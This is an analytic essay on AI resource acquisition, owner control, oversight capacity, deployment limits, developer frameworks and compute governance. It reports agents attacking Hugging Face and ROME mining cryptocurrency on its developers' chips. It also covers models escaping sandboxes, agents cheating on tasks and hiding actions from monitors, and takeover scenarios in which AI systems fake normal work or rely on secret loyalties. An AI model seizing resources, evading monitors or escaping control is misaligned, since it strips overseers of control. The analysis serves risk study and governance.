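Current agents often have little to gain from acquiring resources, because their tasks are too short. Suppose an agent could double its compute by spending two days on getting more, and could then work twice as fast. It would finish a ten-day task in seven days, but a three-day task would take three and a half. Getting more compute would save time only on tasks longer than four days. If the attempt failed half the time, that threshold would rise to eight days, and it would be higher still if failure could get the agent shut down.

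Most of the agents in OpenAI's hacking test worked on a single problem, in runs of a few days at most. Whatever its goal, an agent with so little time will usually do better by working on the task than by gathering resources. This could change as developers give agents projects that last for months. It could also change if copies act for one another, because an agent might then gather resources that only a later copy would use. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did make sacrifices to help other copies, but they sought information about the scoring and didn't accumulate money or hardware.

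That attack also suggests that agents may take resources to complete a task rather than for their own sake. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, companies train agents to solve problems by any means they can find, or at least to convince people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, in ways it thinks people wouldn't consider. An agent trained like this may take extra compute or access when a task seems to require it, and stop seeking more once the task is over. This would explain why agents have seized resources without accumulating them, though it fits ROME less well, because mining coins didn't help with its tasks.

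A motive that is clear in one setting may not carry over to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Choices about self-preservation were among the more sensitive to context. The choices were hypothetical and gave the models no chance to acquire anything, but the results are still a reason to be careful about inferring a fixed desire for resources from one training run or one business game.

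Detection has also helped to keep acquisition small, but the known cases are a biased sample because they include only agents that people noticed. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave more often where they will get caught, since they are worse at predicting what people will detect. More capable systems should make fewer visible attempts, whether or not their goals have improved. If developers penalise an agent for the thefts they discover, they may teach it to avoid discovery. A fall in known incidents could therefore mean that agents had stopped taking resources or had become better at judging when to try.

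## Whether people who use AI gain the same advantage

So far, people have done nearly all the acquiring. They own the data centres and decide what the AI copies running there work on, so an owner can arguably achieve whatever her copies can. The important difference would then be between people who have AI systems working for them and people who don't. This is the most serious objection to the claim that AI systems differ in kind from people, because someone can accept everything about copying and speed and still make it.

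### AI as a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to describe technologies that, like electricity and the internet, can transform a society while people keep control of them. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades and people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of AI's effects should focus less on intelligence and more on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A surgeon's brain is much like that of a healer 5,000 years ago, but her instruments and training let her do far more. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If they are right, the self-change reading should compare AI with a person who has a warehouse of chips, rather than compare the warehouse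 with a brain that runs on 20 watts.

Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the mid-20th century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. But such limits restrict a person using AI as much as an AI system with its own aims, so we can't tell from them which of the two would have the power. They may restrict the person more if she obeys the law and the system doesn't.

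Critics dispute the prediction of slow change. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes present estimates of its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop was too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

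This dispute is mainly about how capable AI will become. A far more capable system could still be a tool if it reliably did what its owner wanted. Its work counts as the owner's power only if the owner can tell it what they want, get it to comply, and check whether it has.

### Instructions and obedience

Telling a system what to do may get harder as it becomes more capable. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to an AI system far more intelligent than they are, even if it tried to follow them. A company's owner might ask for a plan to double profits and receive two proposals whose consequences she can't understand. She could ask the system which one she would prefer, but then the system would be making the choice.

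Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without a scientific breakthrough and without first giving the systems the right goals. One method, common in computer security, is to give a program only the access its job requires.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that this is harder than they suggest. People still had the power to stop the agents, but for several days much of the agents' work did not serve OpenAI's purposes.

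### The limit on attention

Someone may need to check an AI system's work even if the system follows instructions. A person who works 2,000 hours a year and owns 2,000 copies of the system can spend one hour a year on each copy. If the copies run day and night, each does 8,760 hours of work a year.

*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her fast-growing company. A one-hour meeting with her lasts 50 hours for the company, and her eight-hour day covers ten of its working weeks. In that time, her staff may finish a project that she would have cancelled.

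The trade-off is easy to write down. If an owner has H hours a month for checking, spends r hours on each piece of work she checks and checks a share q of all the work, the volume she can oversee is

N = H / (q × r).

A person who has 100 hours a month to read what copies of an AI system produce, and who spends half an hour on each piece, can read everything if the copies produce no more than 200 pieces a month. If they produce 2,000, she has to skip nine in ten or read each one in three minutes.

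*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reads before the company merges it into the product. The company did not limit what its developers could spend on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

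Among developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably wasn't responsible for all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

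The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the extra output took much more compute. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold, from 42 to 856 dollars per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. In the formula R^α, that gives an α of about 0.18, so each doubling of spending went with about 13 per cent more pull requests. This figure is rough because developers were also learning to use the tools and the pull requests were getting larger.

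The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the reviews changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

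These figures imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

This didn't seem to hurt the company. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. One company with unlimited access to AI tools also can't represent the industry, and they think its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

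Gains in coding can also lead to smaller gains in finished software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, developers released less than half as much software per unit of coding activity as before. Possible reasons include review, testing, product decisions and a lack of customers.

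### Letting AI check AI

Some companies have decided that human code review is the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveys developers, quotes StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that people must stay involved at every step, although heavy workloads tire reviewers, who then skim or skip reviews.

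The attention limit therefore applies only to owners who check the work themselves. An owner who trusts her copies to check one another can keep most of the extra output. But she knows less about what they do on her behalf, and her control depends on the reviewing copies acting in her interest and not making the same mistakes as the copies they review.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so the person either ends up approving actions without properly checking them or loses to a less safe competitor. But they consider this requirement an extreme form of oversight and expect people to find better ones.

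An owner could instead have a random sample checked. Suppose copies produce 10,000 pieces of work and a person reads 1 per cent of them. If 500 of the pieces have the same fault, she is almost certain to see at least one. If only five do, she has about a 5 per cent chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding common mistakes but not rare, deliberate sabotage. The owner would have to guard against sabotage in other ways, such as by limiting the damage any one piece of work can do.

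An AI system directing copies for its own ends would also have to check their work, since copies make mistakes and can develop conflicting aims. But it could check the work as fast as they produced it. This would give it an advantage over a careful human owner who checked the work personally, but a much smaller advantage over an owner who had handed the checking to AI.

### Many AI systems in many hands

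Another version of the objection is that no single AI system could use its advantages against everyone else, because other people and companies would have AI systems too. If ten companies each owned a tenth of the world's AI labour and one company's system turned against people, the other nine could use their systems to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour preventing the concentration of power for a related reason. They worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and say the remedy is often to make powerful AI more widely available.

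Karnofsky calls the balance of power a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but argues on Cold Takes that it fails if AI systems share goals that conflict with people's and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people. He compares this to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then join together once they see a chance of winning. So a long period of good behaviour would be weak evidence that the balance was stable.

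How likely this is depends on whether the systems would have the same flaw. Suppose each of the ten companies' systems has a 20 per cent chance of having goals that conflict with people's. If the chances are independent, the probability that six or more systems have such goals is about 0.6 per cent. But if all the companies use the same training method, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it gives every system such goals, the probability is at least 10 per cent, and adding more companies that use the method doesn't reduce it.

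Even systems that all had bad goals might not cooperate, because their goals could differ and they would have to agree on how to divide what they took. The evidence on this is limited. In Andon Labs' simulated markets, models from rival developers made truces and broke them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated much better, but nearly all of them were copies of one model.

Karnofsky's scenario also requires the AI systems to find somewhere to run that people can't shut down. He suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent servers and property. These would belong to people on paper, so the authorities would find it hard to recognise them as a threat. Or the systems could fake the signs of normal work on a company's own servers. Both plans would be easier if owners had stopped closely checking what their systems did.

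There may also be few separate owners. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, argued that training AI has such large economies of scale that one to five companies will probably dominate unless governments coordinate to prevent it. Each might run a million copies of one to three of its best systems. He counts this as about ten minds, which would decide almost everything if they were superintelligent. The millions of copies would then provide only about ten independent checks on one another, and fewer if the companies trained them in similar ways.

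### Ruling with fewer supporters

If owners keep control of their AI systems, the objection succeeds, but the result may not be reassuring. Someone who commands enough AI labour may not need the officials and soldiers who can desert a ruler today. Kokotajlo says that whoever controls all the AI systems "does not need humans".

In the earlier example, a leader can either divide 1,000 dollars among her supporters or buy a public good worth 20 dollars to each person in the country. If she needs 200 supporters, each would get only 5 dollars in cash, so they prefer the public good. If AI systems replace 180 of them, the remaining 20 would get 50 dollars each, so they prefer the cash. The rest of the country then loses the public good, even though the AI systems have no aims of their own and nobody has used force.

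A small group can also carry out a secret plan more easily. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 go along with it and stay silent is about 1 in 24,000. With 20 people, it is about 67 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another, but a plotter who can replace people with software has fewer people who might refuse or report the plot.

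*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone. Developers could give systems secret loyalties that persist after other institutions, such as an army, start to use them. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack or design weapons, which would upset the balance of power even if everyone else used weaker AI.

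All of this assumes that the AI systems obey. Copies of one model tend to refuse or comply together. If the developer has reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, plotters may therefore be worse off than with human soldiers, some of whom would comply. If the developer has trained it to obey one person, nobody is left to refuse, and the decision to obey or refuse, which many soldiers used to make, belongs to whoever controlled the training.

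A group like this would depend less on the support of officials and programmers than rulers do now, but it would still need people for physical work until robots could do it. Kokotajlo expects the owners of superintelligent AI to begin by converting car factories to make robots while paying millions of people to work, with AI systems coaching unskilled workers through their phones. Those workers could strike, as could the people who run power stations and chip factories.

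### Where the difference lies

At present, the difference is mostly between people with compute and people without it. With 100 million dollars, a person can rent the same 2,000 copies as an AI system can, while a person with 50,000 dollars can rent one. Copying also removes some of the difficulty of buying talent that Laine describes. AI may therefore widen the gap between rich and poor actors before it opens one between AI systems and people.

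He and colleagues studied one company where everyone had access to AI. Adopting it raised engineers' output by 27 to 42 per cent depending on their rank, and the differences between ranks were not statistically significant. Managers gained more, about 86 per cent, probably because many of them had written little code before. Access seems to have mattered more than seniority, although the study provides little evidence about people outside the company who had no such tools.

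Whether owners of AI systems keep this advantage depends on how much they continue to understand and control. One test is whether an owner would notice if her systems pursued different goals from hers, and could switch them off and get the work done some other way. If so, their abilities add to her power. Otherwise, owning the hardware would give her much less power than it seems to. Kokotajlo thinks nobody can yet specify what values such systems will have. If developers learned how, he says, between one and a hundred people might choose those values.

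Owners could gradually lose power to their AI systems without any system seizing it. Each time a company replaces human reviewers with AI to keep up with its rivals, it produces more but becomes less able to notice problems. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control over a society is different from a society losing democratic control. By the time owners lose power to their AI systems, a few of them may already have taken most of the public's influence, in which case the change would replace the rulers of people who already had little power.

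## Limits on deployment that follow from the difference

Deployment limits would replace some of the checks that copying an AI system removes, such as the time an employer needs to find and train new workers. Because an AI system can gain from resources in several ways, a limit on one of them may not restrict the others.

| Limit on | What it would block | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | A workforce that grows without recruiting | Developer or cloud company |
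| Speed | Acting faster than people can check | Developer, or whoever receives the actions, such as a bank |
| Inference compute per task | Longer and wider search | The company that runs the model |
| Spending | Hiring and reinvestment | Owner or bank |
| Accounts and rented hardware | Running without an operator | Operator, banks and cloud companies |
| Training successors | Replacement by a more capable system | Developer |

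### Copies and speed

A developer can cap the number of copies of an AI system on its own servers fairly easily, because its software starts each one. The cap slows work more when more of the work can be done in parallel. A firm that uses copies to answer unrelated letters loses half its output if it can run only half as many. But by Amdahl's law, a job with many steps that must happen in order may take hardly any longer with a tenth as many copies.

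The cap is hard to define and enforce. A hundred copies running at ten times normal speed do as much thinking as a thousand at normal speed, so an owner could comply and lose nothing. She could also divide her copies among several cloud companies, none of which would know the total. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can count the copies.

The number of copies that can work together may matter more than the total number. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone. Isolating copies that work on unrelated jobs would prevent little useful work, but the isolation is difficult to enforce. In later tests, agents again found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, according to OpenAI's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

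Limiting how fast an agent can act would give people time to intervene. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes a monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the agent unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In that hour, an agent could take 3,600 actions at one per second, but only 60 at one per minute.

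OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a research agent's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety statement. The control shortens only the last step, because someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

Slow agents are good enough for work that isn't urgent, but much less useful for defending a network against an attacker who has no speed limit. An agent can also do more with each action, for example by writing one script that sends ten thousand payments. A bank could prevent this by limiting the payments themselves.

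### Inference compute per task

A company that runs a model can cap the tokens the model uses on each task, which would restrict the long searches that make a single system more capable. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have kept them all from finishing. The cap would also have interfered with advanced mathematics and programming, where using many tokens helps most.

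The cap can vary by task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a developer can spend 1,000 times as much inference compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. A company could therefore allow a large budget for proofs and a small one for anything that involves breaking into computers, if it can tell them apart. Users who wanted the larger budget would have a reason to disguise their requests.

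A user with ten accounts could also make ten attempts and keep the best. A token limit becomes less strict whenever a better model comes out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

### A cap that loosens every year

Limits on hardware have a similar weakness. Suppose a company may use only 1,000 chips for a system, enough to run 2,000 copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that inference efficiency improves roughly threefold a year, which they consider conservative for models with published weights. At that rate, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies after three years. A limit on spending would loosen even faster, because hardware also gets cheaper. The last column uses their estimate that costs fall fourfold each year.

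| Year | Copies on 1,000 chips | Chips needed for 2,000 copies | Copies on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 333 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 111 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 54,000 | 37 | 128,000 |

To keep the number of copies at 2,000, the company would have to give up 963 of its chips over the three years. A rule could cut the cap to a third of its level each year, but errors in the schedule would compound. If efficiency only doubled each year, the company could run 30 per cent as many copies by the end. If it improved sixfold each year, the high end of the estimates for training, the company could run eight times as many.

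Setting the cap in a different unit might avoid the need for a schedule. A cap on tokens per day would hold the amount of thinking steady, though a better model would achieve more with each token. A cap on finished work, such as payments made or programs changed, is closest to what affects other people, but someone would have to define and count the work separately for every use.

The table also assumes that the company keeps running the same model, although more advanced models may need much more compute. If the best model after three years needed ten times as much compute per copy, 1,000 chips would run 5,400 copies, which is still more than twice the original number, and each copy would be more capable.

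### Costly inference as a natural limit

The cost of running advanced systems might limit their use even if no rule does, as Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Amodei expects a developer's training chips to be enough to run millions of copies of a new model. But if the developer reached a new level of ability by letting the model reason for 100 times as long, instead of by training a bigger one, the same chips could do only 1 per cent as many tasks. They could run 20,000 copies instead of two million, or two million at a hundredth of the speed.

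Ord adds that each tenfold increase in inference compute can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. The first systems that match people might therefore cost more to run than people cost to hire. In that case, their owners couldn't earn large profits to spend on more copies, and researchers could study a few systems before there were many. Stealing a model would also be less worthwhile, because the thief would still have to pay to run it. A system that escaped with its own weights would face the same cost.

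High costs are more likely to prevent mass use than to prevent a single use. Ord warns that someone who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about biological weapons, might be willing to pay for it. A system trying to escape from its developer would also need to succeed only once.

Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly since 2023. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall per year and another of 13-fold on average. At these rates, prices fall a hundredfold in about two to three years. Suppose doing one person's work for a year takes 5 million dollars of inference, 100 times the cost of a copy in the opening example. The cost would match a salary of 200,000 dollars in between 15 months and two years.

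Some of the fall in prices comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't let the same chips run more copies. Threefold yearly gains in efficiency would take about four years to make up a factor of 100, or about two years if the world's stock of AI chips also keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The need for a lot of inference compute therefore delays deployment by a few years at most, although each new system with that need could face a new delay.

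Developers might also be able to remove the delay through training. They can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Ord thinks it is unclear whether this would work as well for language models, and in 2025 he had not seen a laboratory succeed with it.

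### Money, accounts and successors

An owner can limit an agent's spending through the account it uses, but most commercial work requires some purchases. The agents that ran vending machines, for example, had to buy stock before they could sell anything. A limit on what an agent keeps would interfere less with the work. The owner could let it spend 500 dollars a week on stock and have customers pay into an account that only she controls. The agent could then run the business without accumulating anything, and the income would compound only for the owner.

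Neither rule prevents an agent from taking resources that never pass through the account. ROME spent no money when it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' chips, and the attack tool Symantec found was built to run on strangers' models at their expense.

Restrictions on opening accounts and renting hardware would keep an AI system dependent on its operator. The operator can withhold passwords and network access, and banks and cloud companies can check who their customers are. These restrictions would also take up honest users' time. If each of 2,000 copies of a system needed one new account a week and a person took five minutes to open each account, the work would occupy about four full-time employees.

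These checks fail if a person lends the system her name or if the system uses stolen credentials. Ord also expects customer checks to be less effective for inference than for training, because many more companies can supply the hardware and it doesn't all have to be in one place.

Another approach is to set rules for a whole group of agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph" that defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Rewards and penalties would make obeying the rules an agent's best choice, even if training had given it the wrong goals.

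Penalties such as fines work only if the agent has something to lose. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not, so a fine would probably have had little effect on them. Penalties may work better on agents that keep a budget and a reputation from one job to the next, but those agents also have more use for accumulated resources.

A rule against training successors without permission would address the self-change reading most directly. A developer can enforce it on large training runs because they take up much of its hardware. But excluding AI systems from research would be very expensive, since developers now rely on them to write code. A narrower rule could let the systems do research but require a person to approve each run. That person would face the same problem as the code reviewers who approved more and more changes without comment, and might not notice how a system had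 chosen the training data. The rule would also have to cover inference, because one model's answers can be used to train the next.

### What company frameworks limit

AI developers publish frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model has "High" self-improvement capability, which requires stronger security, if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

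OpenAI treats replication and resource acquisition less strictly, placing them in a "research category" along with surviving and resisting shutdown. It commits to studying the risk and developing tests, but sets no threshold at which it would stop because it says its account of how these abilities would cause severe harm isn't mature enough yet.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets out three levels of risk for loss of control, and one example of the highest is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it calls these levels exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

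All of these thresholds depend on what a model can do, and none is based on the number of copies, their speed or the amount of inference compute. The closest to a limit on scale is a requirement that models with High cybersecurity capability have safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but it gives no figure for "large-scale".

There is a practical case for basing limits on a model's abilities rather than on the number of copies, because a company can test abilities before release, while the number of copies changes from day to day. But tests of one copy can miss what a group can do, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how it is deployed, such as releasing the weights, allowing users to train the model further or adding major features. Its examples don't include running many more copies.

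Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The policy is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and it provides for external review. Anthropic describes it as voluntary, and one appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Competition would also put pressure on a voluntary cap on copies, because customers who wanted more could buy them elsewhere.

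### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI limited its most capable models mainly by choosing who could use them and for what. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

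OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with access for other defenders planned for later. OpenAI took a similar approach on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a few vetted customers received it first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Access customers over the following weeks.

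Releasing a model in stages lets the developer look for faults while few copies are running, but finding rare faults requires a large first stage. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case, while a trial of 300,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. A trial that large may itself cause harm.

OpenAI warned that its monitors might also stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but when a program uses the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring during research takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. With that overhead, the 100 million dollars in the opening example would pay for about 1,670 copies instead of 2,000.

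### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its own work after the attack on Hugging Face, and again after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Research use of its leading models in runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Case-by-case review and stricter isolation; many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August |
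| Two weeks, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Security work and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Attack tests, repairs and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

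A pause is much easier to define than a limit on copies because it sets the cap at zero. OpenAI said the changes to its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety research to the new systems first. The pauses covered training and internal work, so they did not reduce the number of copies OpenAI's customers could run.

The August measures did not prevent another breach. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model got around the network restrictions. OpenAI paused training and set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said that none of these routes was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing. It resumed training after making repairs, and its frontier training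 now runs without live internet access.

OpenAI decided when each pause should end. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, and training had already resumed three weeks earlier.

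## Governing hardware and the right to own it

An AI system gains a lot from extra chips, and it can't run without any chips at all. Somebody has to make the chips, power them and give the system access, and governments can regulate each of these steps. Human ability is much harder to control this way, because no state can measure it reliably or move it from one person to another.

### Why chips are easier to govern than people

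*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed version of this argument. It says compute is detectable because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. It cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Two users can't use the same computing power at once, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm.

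Inspectors can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but they rate human talent low for measurability and medium for the rest. Citation counts, for example, are a poor guide to how much a scientist will achieve. Civil liberties also rightly limit a state's control over people, so a government that can refuse to license the export of 10,000 chips has much less right to stop 10,000 engineers from changing jobs.

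An AI project needs people as well as chips, and people can limit it by refusing to work on it. Sastry and colleagues mention the Google employees whose protest led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract. If AI systems did most of the research, this check would weaken and control of hardware would matter more.

The argument for governing AI through hardware has always been stronger for training than for running copies. Sastry and colleagues concede that the computer running a single copy is extremely difficult to find, because a copy needs so little compute. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. That exemption would cover an AI system running a few copies on a rented server.

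### Cheaper models and scattered chips

Better algorithms have since weakened the argument for training too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years and 4 × 10^22 in five. To keep finding such models, regulators would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers could eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

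Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Models with published weights are also hard to govern, because a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to estimates used by Scher and colleagues. An owner can get better results from such a model by spending more on inference, or run more copies as inference gets cheaper, and neither increases its training compute.

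Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but some have found ways to spread the work out. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. It used a trillion tokens of text, which implies about 6 × 10^22 operations, or less than a hundredth of 10^25. Copies of a trained model working on separate jobs hardly need to communicate, so an owner who wants to hide them can scatter them much more easily than a training run.

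The largest training runs are still hard to hide. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that a small model could be trained on one computer unnoticed. But they say that going well beyond models like GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone doing this secretly would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Regulators therefore have a better chance of spotting the training of a much more capable successor than of noticing extra copies of an existing model.

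### What existing rules measure

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, order a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, including its abilities and its number of business users, but the training figure does not depend on how many copies of the model are running.

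California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act also uses revenue. Customers pay developers for use, so revenue probably tracks the number of running copies better than training compute does. But the revenue test applies to the company that made the model. An escaped system that earned just enough to rent its own hardware would have a tiny income, and its only legal developer would be the company it had escaped from.

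Export controls depend on how powerful a chip is and where it is going. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes how the United States, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan, restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. In January 2025, the United States introduced a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, but the second Trump administration later withdrew from it. In Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap in AI.

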